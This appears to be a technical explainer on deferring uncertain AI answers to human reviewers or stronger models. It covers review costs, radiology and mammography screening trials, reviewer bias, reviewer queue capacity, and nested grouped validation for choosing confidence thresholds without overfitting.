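Deferred questions can go to a person instead of a stronger model. Researchers can run a stronger model on every test question and count its errors. Paying people to answer them all is expensive, so many evaluations assume that reviewers are always right or right at a fixed rate. But a reviewer's accuracy can depend on which cases they receive and what the system shows with them.

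This section's evidence on human reviewers comes from radiology studies that used image classifiers, not VLMs. One study uses a VLM to advise reviewers, but the reviewers in its reported results are also models.

### The price of an avoided error

The small model from the cascade example is right on 80% of 1,000 questions. It keeps 700 answers, of which 8% are wrong, and defers 300, of which 48% would have been wrong. A reviewer spends 2 minutes on each deferred question and gets 10% of them wrong.

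The review takes 10 hours and reduces the errors on those 300 questions from 144 to 30, which is about 5.3 minutes of review for each of the 114 errors avoided. The accepted answers contain another 56 errors, so 86 remain in total, and the system's error rate falls from 20% to 8.6%.

The 114 is a net figure. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the model was right, they correct about 130 wrong answers and replace about 16 right ones with wrong ones.

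| Reviewer's error rate on deferred questions | Errors avoided | Minutes per error avoided | System error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 4.2 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 114 | 5.3 | 8.6% |
| 25% | 69 | 8.7 | 13.1% |
| 40% | 24 | 25 | 17.6% |
| 48% | 0 | no gain | 20.0% |

Even a perfect reviewer leaves an error rate of 5.6%, because the 56 wrong answers that were accepted never reach review. A reviewer who is wrong on a quarter of the deferred questions still lowers the error rate, but takes about twice as long per avoided error as a perfect reviewer.

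The last reviews can also take much more time per error avoided than these averages show. Suppose the model would be wrong on 20% of the 100 deferred questions closest to the threshold, and on 62% of the other 200. With a 10% reviewer error rate, the 200 take 3.8 minutes per error avoided and the last 100 take 20 minutes. If an avoided error is worth 10 minutes of a reviewer's time, the system should defer 200 questions instead of 300, even though the average for all 300 is below 10 minutes.

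### Real radiologists, with and without the model's help

The chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, tests deferral on radiologists' recorded readings, pooled into one composite reader. That reader was no more accurate unaided than the AI tool, so sending every question to a person would have corrected almost no errors on balance. Always showing the reader the tool's output raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 92.3%.

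Choosing among the model, an unaided reader and a reader guided by the model worked much better. The table compares the best single option with a rule that chooses between the model and the unaided reader, and with one that can also choose the guided reader.

| Dataset | Best single option | Model or unaided reader | Guidance as a third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (recorded readings) | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
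| CheXpert (simulated guidance) | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (simulated guidance) | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The 97.5% is the best result from 40 combinations of rule and input, so it is probably a little optimistic. Picking the best result can't explain the whole gain, though, since most of the combinations beat every option used alone. The weakest combinations, which used a formal learning-to-defer loss and image features, stayed at about 92%. For the two larger datasets, the researchers simulated the model and the guided reader by flipping correct labels at rates that depended on the finding, so those results depend on differences between readers that the researchers built in.

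The researchers attribute the two-way rule's failure on Collab-CXR to overfitting. This is not very convincing, because the three-way rule was trained on the same images and did well even when it was given only the finding in question. Unless the two-way rule failed for some other reason, guidance must make the reader much better than both alternatives on some findings and much worse on others. It would be worth confirming this for each finding separately, with more readers, before anyone builds a service on it.

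The deferral rate of 38% counts questions about findings, not X-rays. A rule based only on the finding makes the same choices for every image. For example, it might always send fractures to the radiologist and leave another finding to the model. The radiologist would then have to open every X-ray, so the time saved could be far less than 62%.

### Mammography screening

Screening mammograms are a good test for deferral because most show no cancer, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, trained and tested a classifier on about 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. The system labels an examination normal if its cancer score is below a low threshold, and the radiologist reads the rest. If the score is above a high threshold,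 the system also raises an alert, as a safety net in case the radiologist considers the examination normal.

A model that is worse than a radiologist overall can still improve the result if it decides only the cases on which it is better. On data from two sites that were new to the classifier, it found 84.6% of the cancers when it decided every case, against 87.2% for the average radiologist, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, against 93.4%. With referral, the combined system found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone, correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women, and left the radiologist 63% fewer examinations to read.

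This was a simulation. For referred cases, the researchers reused decisions that radiologists had made without AI in ordinary practice, and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. They also included only cancers that screening had found, so the results don't show how the system would handle cancers that the original readers missed. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

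The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

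| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives (calculated from recalls) | 1.46% | 1.45% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, at practically the same rate of false positives. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

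*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in MASAI, one radiologist read the examinations with AI scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read an examination, so the trial didn't test whether a model's answer can be accepted without human review. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from these marks and how much came from using the score to assign one or two readers. The workload figure counts readings rather than minutes, so it would miss any extra time radiologists spend on marked images.

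Removing the human reader from low-risk cases saves more work but lets some errors through. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which the AI reads first and only high-risk cases go to a radiologist. This could cut human readings by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The same rate would mean missing about seven of the 262 cancers in MASAI's double-reading group. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists would use the time saved.

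The Swedish results may not carry over to other programmes. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one type of machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, and that the economic analysis was unfinished. A trial in England, described in CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), should provide evidence from another programme. It is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

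### How deferral changes the reviewer's work

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may not predict their accuracy on deferred ones, because blur or an unusual presentation that makes a case hard for the model may make it hard for the reviewer too. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% of all questions might be wrong on 25% of the deferred ones, which would raise the system's error rate in the example from 8.6% to 13.1%.

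Deferral also changes how often a reviewer sees each kind of case. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the system removes 63% of examinations without removing any cancers, the rate among the rest rises to about 13.5 in 1,000. Radiologists might look more carefully, or might recall more healthy women because they expect to find cancer more often. Leibig and colleagues' simulation can't capture either effect, because the radiologists made their decisions while reading the unfiltered mix of examinations.

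Showing the reviewer the model's answer can help or hurt. In the example, suppose that a reviewer who disagrees with the model switches to its answer a fifth of the time. Among the 144 deferred questions that the model gets wrong, this replaces about 26 correct reviewer answers with wrong ones. Among the 156 that the model gets right, it corrects only about 3 reviewer errors. The system's error rate rises from 8.6% to 10.9%.

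The same habit would do slightly more good than harm on the 700 answers the system accepts, because the model is right on 92% of them. Seeing the model's answer is therefore riskiest on the questions a confidence threshold sends to review. A reviewer who knows that the model is right 80% of the time overall will trust it too much on deferred questions, where it is right only 52% of the time. Telling reviewers that the model deferred, and how often it is right when it does, might correct for this, or it might make them dismiss the model's answer altogether. None of the studies described here measures which happens.

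Leibig and colleagues' design avoids the problem by hiding the model's classification on referred cases. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026), a classifier flags possible findings on a chest X-ray, and MedGemma 27B, a medical VLM, writes arguments for and against each one. The arguments are meant to keep clinicians from relying too heavily on the flags. The researchers tested this on 500 X-rays, using GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B in place of a doctor.

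| Simulated doctor | Information | Accepted flags that were right | True findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | X-ray only | 40.8% | 55.6% |
| | X-ray and arguments | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | X-ray only | 32.0% | 62.6% |
| | X-ray and arguments | 41.1% | 60.6% |

The arguments helped GPT-4o mini on both measures. They made Qwen3-VL-8B more selective, but it lost a few true findings. Neither result shows how a radiologist would respond, since written arguments may sway a model differently.

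The test does show two risks in reviewing only what a model flags. First, the classifier flagged only 65% of the true findings, and the simulated doctors could not add any it had missed. Second, the simulated doctors could reject correct flags. The classifier flagged eight of the nine cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and both simulated doctors rejected all eight when given the arguments.

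An organisation can measure these effects in a pilot by giving reviewers a random mix of deferred and accepted questions and showing the model's answer on only some of them. The mix prevents reviewers from inferring that the model was unsure, and their answers to the accepted questions help check the selective risk. The pilot also needs a second group of reviewers who are told which questions were deferred, to measure the effect of knowing this.

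### Finding the cheapest rule that meets a target

A reviewer's accuracy on deferred questions determines how many the system has to defer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, build this into a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use. Let $c(t)$ be the coverage at threshold $t$, $a(t)$ the accuracy of the accepted answers, and $a_h$ the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred ones. The reliability of the whole system is

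$$R(t) = c(t)\,a(t) + (1-c(t))\,a_h.$$

The formula for average cost is the same as for a cascade, but with a fixed price per review instead of the price of a call to the stronger model. READY picks the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then tests the same threshold on another set. The system qualifies only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval meets the target.

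In the earlier example, reliability is $0.7 \times 0.92 + 0.3 \times 0.90$, or 91.4%. We can also solve the formula for the reviewer's accuracy. To reach 90% reliability, the reviewer must be right on at least 85.3% of deferred questions, before any allowance for sampling error.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records, which involved text and structured data but no images. Each agent answered a clinical question, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. The reliability target was 76%. The researchers assumed a reviewer would get 90% of the deferred audits right, because nobody reviewed them.

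| Agent's model | Accuracy with no review | Sent to review | Lower bound on reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed the least review but did not qualify, because it accepted so many of its own answers that even a perfect reviewer could not have raised the lower bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target on the first set of cases sent every answer to review.

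The last column is the most useful for testing the assumption about reviewers. If they were right on only 80% of the deferred audits, Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail to. GPT-5.6 Luna leaves reviewers almost no room for error. The assumed accuracy of 90% is the same at every threshold, but Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer's accuracy may vary with the threshold, because a system that defers fewer cases may be sending harder ones.

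Reviewers' accuracy can also limit the reliability of the whole system. At every threshold in the study, the accepted answers were less than 90% accurate, so no amount of review could raise reliability above the reviewers' assumed 90%. To reach 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review, so an organisation would pay for an AI system and still have to pay people to do nearly all of the work.

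### Planning for a queue

Assigning the same cost to every review ignores the fixed number of hours reviewers have in a day. Some fields already have too few reviewers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week in understaffed programmes, where wider screening age ranges are expected to add to the workload.

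Let $N$ be the number of questions that arrive each day, $K$ the number of reviews that the staff can finish, and $\rho$ the share of their time that the plan fills. The share of questions the system can defer is then at most

$$d = \rho\,\frac{K}{N}.$$

One reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each question can finish 240 in an 8-hour day. If a system receives 1,000 questions a day and defers 30%, it sends the reviewer 300, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After five working days, 300 questions are waiting, which is more than a full day's work.

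Deferring exactly 24% would still cause long waits, because questions arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and variable review times averaging 2 minutes, a question waits an average of $2\rho/(1-\rho)$ minutes before its review starts, where $\rho$ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. That is 8 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Keeping the reviewer busy no more than 80% of the time would limit deferral to about 19% of questions.

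When staff can't review every deferred question, the error rate depends on which ones they skip. Suppose they can review only 240 of the 300 deferred questions, and the model's answers to the other 60 go out unreviewed. If these are the last 60 to arrive, they are a typical sample of the deferred questions. The system then makes about 23 more errors, and its error rate rises from 8.6% to 10.9%. If they are the 60 on which the model is most confident, they all come from the group near the threshold, where the model is wrong 20% of the time. The system then makes at most about 6 more errors, and its error rate rises to no more than 9.2%.

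The number of deferrals can change even when the threshold is fixed. If a new camera or a batch of poor scans lowers the model's confidence, the deferral rate might rise from 24% to 35% overnight, and one reviewer would face nearly 12 hours of work. The system can instead defer a fixed share of questions each day, which limits the reviewers' workload but lets more errors through on difficult days. An organisation has to decide whether to let the workload or the error rate vary, or keep extra reviewers on call.

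Updating the model can also change the mix of cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version of a mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. Under MASAI's reading rule, that would send more of these cancers to two readers. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%, so the update would not have sent more of them to two readers.

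A shortage of reviewers may also affect some people more than others. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* that medical models are often less reliable for some groups of patients, which affects when a system should defer. Their method assigns each case to models specialised for different groups, a clinician, or a combination, while limiting the clinician's workload. With a plain threshold, patients for whom the model is less confident would be deferred more often and wait longer, so an organisation should record waiting times by patient group as well as overall.

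How long a question can wait depends on how the answer will be used. A screening result can usually wait until the next morning. The woman with the tablets may need her answer within minutes, because a correct reading of the label won't help after she has taken the wrong dose. The system therefore needs a time limit for handing her question to a volunteer. If no volunteer is free by then, it should tell her that it can't confirm the dose and suggest another source, such as a pharmacist, rather than give her the answer it had rejected as unreliable.

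## Choosing a rule on grouped data without overfitting

Before a system can send a question to a reviewer or a stronger model, a developer has to choose a confidence signal, the settings of the selector if there is one, a threshold and a recipient. Four signals, five selector settings, ten thresholds and two recipients already allow up to 400 rules.

The usual approach is to try the rules on labelled examples and keep the one that scores best. That score overstates how well the rule will do on new examples, because the rule won partly by luck, and every further choice made on the same labels adds to the problem. Many image questions may also share one photo or one patient, in which case their labels contain less information than the same number of labels from separate photos or patients.

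### The best of twenty rules

Suppose a developer compares 20 rules on 100 accepted answers each, and every rule has a true selective risk of 10%. Some will make 7 errors by chance and others 13. If the rules' errors are independent, the best rule will appear to have a risk of about 4.8% on average. (A normal approximation gives 4.4%. The standard error is 3 points, and the lowest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean.)

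| Rules compared | Average apparent risk of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.3% |

Real rules accept many of the same answers, so they share many errors and the bias is smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between any two rules' errors cuts the bias by about half. More data also reduces it. With 1,000 accepted answers per rule, the best of 20 independent rules would appear to have a risk of about 8.2%.

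All 20 rules in this example are equally good, so the developer hasn't chosen a bad one. The harm comes from believing the estimate and promising an error rate below 5%. When the rules do differ, the winner is often better than the others, but usually by less than it seems.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this kind of bias on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing a model configuration by its test score inflated the reported AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, by 0.040 on average. Choosing the best of ten random seeds inflated it by 0.045, although a lucky seed is almost useless for predicting performance on new data. Computing preprocessing steps such as scaling on all the data, a mistake that textbooks warn about, added at most 0.005.

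The seed effect disappeared by 5,000 rows, but the median dataset had only about 1,900. Some of the gain from choosing among configurations remained even at 100,000 rows, which Roth attributes to real differences between models. The results come from a single-author preprint, and Roth leaves open whether they hold for images, text or grouped data.

Thresholds overfit too. In the medical VQA study described earlier, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried the simplest method, taking the lowest threshold that kept the error rate on the labelled questions at or below 20%. On the test questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of the 778 cases where this method produced a threshold.

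A failure rate of about half is roughly what one should expect, because a threshold that only just meets the limit is about as likely to exceed it as to stay below it on new questions. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes also favours thresholds that passed by luck. The count includes thresholds that exceeded the limit only slightly, so it doesn't show how serious the failures were. The label budgets ranged from 100 to 2,500 questions. Excesses tend to be smaller with more labels, and they were smaller for Whitehead and colleagues, who set their thresholds on about 22,000 questions.

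### Why a random split isn't enough

If the questions are independent, a developer can remove the selection bias by testing the chosen rule on a random set of held-out questions. This doesn't work when the questions share images. Suppose a photo of a tablet box has glare over half the label, and the model gets most of the five questions about the photo wrong. A random split might put four of the questions in the training data and one in the test set.

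A selector that receives a representation of the image can learn that answers about a particular photo tend to be wrong. It then gives the fifth answer about that photo a low score, which makes the selector look accurate in the test but won't help with photos it has never seen.

A plain threshold can't overfit to individual photos, but the test can still be misleading. If the labelled photos are sharper than those users will send, the questions used to set the threshold and the questions used to test it will both be easier than users' questions. The test will then seem to confirm a threshold that is too low.

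*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) shows how large the first effect can be, using radio signals instead of images. A classifier had to distinguish two types of drone using short segments cut from longer recordings. Its macro-F1 score (an average over the classes that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.74 when segments of the same recording could be in both training and test data, but fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing, when whole recordings were held out.

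With only eight recordings, four of each drone, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A second analysis in the same preprint gives 0.52 for grouped data. Either way, the classifier seems to have recognised individual recordings and learned little about the drones that carried over to new recordings.

Shulman also simulated the effect with data in which the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. Each recording had a random signature unrelated to the class. As the signature grew stronger, accuracy measured with a random split rose from 63% to 100%, while accuracy on new recordings fell from 62% to about 49%.

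Repeating the random split many times doesn't help. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that the results can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, because every split has information about the same people on both sides.

How to group the data depends on what will be new when the system is in use. If a hospital will only ask new questions about scans it has already labelled, splitting by question is correct. If new patients will arrive, all of a patient's scans have to stay in the same split, and if the system will move to a new hospital, the test set should hold out whole hospitals. Clips from one recording also belong together, as do the pages of one document.

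Groups can also be less obvious than a shared image. MathVerse, the visual mathematics benchmark, presents each problem in six versions, which should stay in the same split if the system will face new problems. Questions may also share wording. In the medical study, a classifier given only the question's text and its benchmark category ranked answers to SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, better than a probe trained on everyday photographs (AUROC 0.79 against 0.70). Such a classifier is useful if users keep asking the same kinds of question. If they will ask different kinds, the developer should hold out whole question types to measure how much of the benefit remains.

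### How much information a group contains

Keeping each group in a single split prevents a selector from being tested on images it was trained on, but errors within a group are still correlated. The design effect, from survey statistics, measures how much this correlation reduces the information in a sample.

Let there be $n$ answers in groups of $m$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors on two answers in the same group, and let different groups be independent. If each answer's error has variance $\sigma^2$, each pair within a group has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. Adding these up gives the variance of the average error rate:

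$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. For 2,000 questions on 400 images, with five per image and a within-image correlation of 0.4, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.6$, so the effective sample size is about 769.

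| Within-image correlation | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,429 |
| 0.4 | 769 |
| 1 | 400 |

If the true risk is 10%, the standard error grows from 0.67 to 1.08 percentage points. The bias from picking the best rule grows in about the same proportion, because it depends on how much the rules' results vary by chance.

Asking more questions about the same images soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.4, asking ten questions about each of the 400 images would raise the effective sample size only to 870, and asking more could never raise it above 1,000. Labelling another 400 images with five questions each would double it from 769 to 1,538.

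Uneven groups make matters worse. If half of the 400 images have one question and the other half have nine, the average is still five, but the effective number drops to about 515. (For uneven groups, $m$ in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of answers.)

Baygin and colleagues recommend counting only the groups. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the aim is to predict results for new people. This is the safest count, but it is exactly right only if all of a person's segments succeed or fail together. If the correlation between outcomes for the same person's segments were 0.4, the 600 segments would count as about 70 independent units.

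For selective risk, the relevant groups contain only the accepted answers. The design effect is close to 1 if a strict threshold accepts only one or two answers per image, and it increases if a looser threshold accepts more. A developer should therefore estimate the correlation and the group sizes at the threshold the system will use.

In the medical study, the share of answers that could be accepted depended on which unit was treated as independent. Five models answered every question, and many questions shared an image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each answer as independent, one trained probe could accept 26.9% of SLAKE answers under a guaranteed 20% error limit. It could accept 6.0% when they treated each question as independent, and none when they treated each image as independent. The threshold based on individual answers also exceeded the limit on the test questions, with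 a risk of 20.9% averaged over questions.

### Nested grouped validation

Nested grouped validation addresses both problems. It chooses the rule on one set of groups and measures the result on others, then rotates the groups so that each is used for measurement.

1. Define the group by what will be new in use, such as a photo, a patient or a hospital.
2. Lock away a test set made up of whole groups. Don't look at its results until the rule is final.
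3. Divide the remaining groups into outer folds, keeping each group whole.
4. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other groups into inner folds, again keeping groups whole, and use these to choose the signal, the selector's settings, the threshold and the recipient. Train any selector, and compute any preprocessing, only on the groups assigned to training.
5. Apply the chosen rule to the outer fold that was set aside and record the result. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each outer fold.
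6. Fix the final rule by running the same selection procedure on all the groups outside the locked test set.
7. Score the final rule once on the locked test set, and compute intervals by resampling whole groups.

The outer folds may lead to different rules. Their combined result estimates how well the selection procedure works, and the locked test set measures the performance of the one rule the developer will use. If the developer adjusts the threshold after a disappointing test result, the test set has become part of the selection, and the next version needs a new test set.

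This invented example has 12 photos with five questions each. The penalty is 4 points for an accepted error and 1 point for a withheld answer. The candidates are rule A (the model's answer probability), rule B (agreement across repeated answers) and rule C (P(True)), each with a fixed threshold. The developer holds out six photos and divides the other six into three outer folds of two photos each.

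| Outer fold | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 errors, 2 withheld: 2 points | 2 errors, 1 withheld: 9 points | 1 error, 3 withheld: 7 points |
| 2 | 2 errors, 1 withheld: 9 points | 0 errors, 3 withheld: 3 points | 1 error, 2 withheld: 6 points |
| 3 | 1 error, 2 withheld: 6 points | 1 error, 3 withheld: 7 points | 1 error, 4 withheld: 8 points |
| Total | 17 points | 19 points | 21 points |

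If we chose and scored the rule on all six photos, rule A would have a penalty of 17 points, or 0.57 per question. The nested procedure gives a higher penalty. Because the thresholds are fixed and nothing is trained, the inner comparison just adds up the points from the other two folds.

- With fold 1 set aside, rule B has the lowest cost on folds 2 and 3 (10 points, against 15 for A and 14 for C). It then costs 9 points on fold 1.
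- With fold 2 set aside, rule A has the lowest cost on folds 1 and 3 (8 points). It then costs 9 points on fold 2.
- With fold 3 set aside, rule A narrowly wins on folds 1 and 2 (11 points, against 12 for B). It then costs 6 points on fold 3.

The total is 24 points, or 0.80 per question. The selective risk is 19% (5 errors in 26 accepted answers), compared with 12% (3 in 25) in the direct comparison. The nested estimate may be a little pessimistic, because each choice used only four photos, while the final choice uses six.

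Rule A does best on all six photos, so the developer makes no further changes to it and applies it to the locked test set. There it makes 4 errors and withholds 5 answers, for a total penalty of 21 points, or 0.70 per question.

To find an interval, the developer draws six photos at random from the six in the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all five answers to each photo together. The developer then recalculates the cost, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two rules, the developer should apply both to the same draws and look at the difference in cost.

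Suppose rule A costs 10, 9, 2, 0, 0 and 0 points on the six test photos. The standard error is 0.35 points per question, compared with 0.25 if the 30 questions were independent. The 95% interval, about 0 to 1.4, includes 1.0, the cost of withholding everything, so six photos are too few to show that the rule is worth using.

The spread of the fold scores cannot replace this interval, because the folds share most of their training data. Roth found that dividing that spread by the square root of the number of folds, a common shortcut, gave "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 55% of the time.

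### How published studies split their data

Published studies differ in whether they keep groups together and in how clearly they say so.

Whitehead and colleagues divided the VQA v2 validation questions into 40% for training the selector, 10% for tuning it and 50% for testing. According to their appendix, no image appears in more than one part. This matters because the benchmark has several questions per image (about 5.4 in its training set). The researchers also used the 40% portion to validate the VQA models, but this doesn't affect the test questions.

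Huang and colleagues divided the questions in VL-RouterBench in a 7:1:2 ratio for training, tuning and testing. They say the split is meant to keep the final evaluation independent, but they don't mention shared images when describing it. That omission doesn't show that images cross the split, but it is worth checking because several of the source datasets have more than one question per image. InfoVQA, for example, has 30,035 questions on 5,485 infographics. VL-RouterBench uses only part of these datasets, so it may contain fewer repeats.

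They also chose among rules for their main results, training the routers with six settings for the cost penalty and reporting each router at the setting with the best combined score. They used the tuning data to choose router settings, but in their account of the results they don't say whether they also used it to choose which of the six penalty settings to report. With about 6,100 test questions and only six settings, any bias from this choice is probably small.

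Khanmohammadi and colleagues split their medical data by question. Every SLAKE image in the test half also appears in the half used for setting thresholds, as do the images for 97% of the test questions in PATH-VQA, a pathology benchmark. The third benchmark has one question per image, so its two halves share no images. They say that their main guarantees for SLAKE and PATH-VQA apply to new questions about the same images, and they repeat the calculations with images as the unit.

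Counting images instead of questions gives a more cautious threshold, but the test set still shares images with the training set. A probe retrained on SLAKE questions could still accept 30.6% of answers when the researchers counted images, compared with 37.6% when they counted questions. The probe may have benefited from this overlap. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data by image would directly measure performance on new images.

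In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to identify mammography examinations that don't need a radiologist's review. They used five folds, each with 70% of cases for training, 10% for updating a provisional threshold during training, and 20% for testing. They kept all images from a screening case in the same part of the split and gave every part a similar share of cancers.

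They also counted cases rather than images to calculate their error bound, because treating several images of the same woman as independent would make the bound too narrow. A case counts as dismissed only if all its images score below the threshold. In one of their two datasets, each woman had only one examination, so keeping each case's images together also kept each woman's images together.

In the brain MRI study described earlier, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues chose and evaluated thresholds on the same slices and gave no confidence intervals for coverage. Such intervals should come from resampling whole patients, because slices from the same patient may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.4, the 1,206 slices from 150 patients would provide about as much information as 316 independent slices.

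| Study | Split | Are groups kept apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehead and colleagues | 40/10/50 | yes, by image |
| Huang and colleagues | 70/10/20 | not specified in the description of the split |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, medical VQA | two halves, by question | no for SLAKE and PATH-VQA, as the study states |
| Shafie and colleagues | five folds, each 70/10/20 | yes, by screening case |
| Sabbaghziarani and colleagues | none, best threshold on the scored slices | not applicable |

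In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) used nested selection to set the uncertainty threshold for a classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. The classifier analyses each image several times with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of its predictions measures its uncertainty. Earlier pathology studies had set the threshold by hand after seeing the validation data, which Dolezal and colleagues call a form of data leakage.

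One study chose the threshold by nested cross-validation within the training data, then applied it unchanged to patients from other institutions. In one of these external datasets, the confident predictions were 97.5% accurate, compared with 85.3% for a standard model that answered every case. This is a good result for a preset threshold, but the task had only two possible answers and the models are now old.

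### When a simpler design is better

The main objection to nested grouped validation is its cost. Baygin and colleagues give the number of times a developer has to train a model as

$$K_o\,(K_i\,|\Lambda| + 1),$$

where $K_o$ is the number of outer folds, $K_i$ the number of inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ the number of candidate settings. Five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 candidates require 405 training runs. For a small network like Whitehead and colleagues' selector, this may be manageable. At up to 120 GPU-hours per run, the reported ceiling for training SIEVES, it would take as much as 48,600 GPU-hours.

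Much of this computation is avoidable. The answering model only has to answer each question once, and the developer can reuse the stored answers in every fold. The developer can also test any number of thresholds on stored confidence scores without training anything. Only a learned selector or router has to be retrained for each fold. A developer choosing between the model's own answer probability and P(True) can therefore run the whole procedure in minutes.

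Noise is harder to avoid. With 20 patients, five outer folds and four inner folds, each inner model trains on 12 patients and is tested on four. The choice of rule may then depend on one difficult patient, and may differ between outer folds. Rare outcomes cause the same problem in larger datasets. One dataset used by Shafie and colleagues has 5,997 cases but only 149 with cancer, so the 10% used to set the provisional threshold contains about 15 cancers. Missing one more of them lowers the detection rate by almost 7 percentage points.

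If there are many groups, one held-out set is usually enough. Whitehead and colleagues had more than 106,000 test questions, and rotating the folds would have added little. Similarly, Baygin and colleagues argue that a single test on a large, untouched set is enough when the rule is completely fixed in advance, because there is nothing left to choose.

With few groups, comparing fewer rules often works better than using a more elaborate procedure. In the 20-rule example, cutting the list to five reduces the expected bias from about 5.2 points to 3.4 without any new labels. A developer with data from 20 patients could compare two or three signals that have worked in similar applications, with one or two thresholds each, and use grouped folds to estimate the result.

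The developer may not lose much by leaving out the other signals. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on 15 combinations of model and medical dataset, and no score had the highest AUROC in more than a third of them. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the other eight differed significantly from BICR, the trained probe the group developed. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out moderate differences, but the results suggest that a search over many signals on a small dataset will often select one by chance.

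The developer could also choose the signal on a public dataset and save the local labels for the threshold and the final test. The public data may favour the wrong signal for the local images, but the choice no longer inflates the local result. With so few groups, the locked test set may still be too small to support a strict error limit. In that case, the developer could start by having people review every answer, then use the reviewed cases from new patients as the next test set.

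## Guaranteed error limits and where they fail

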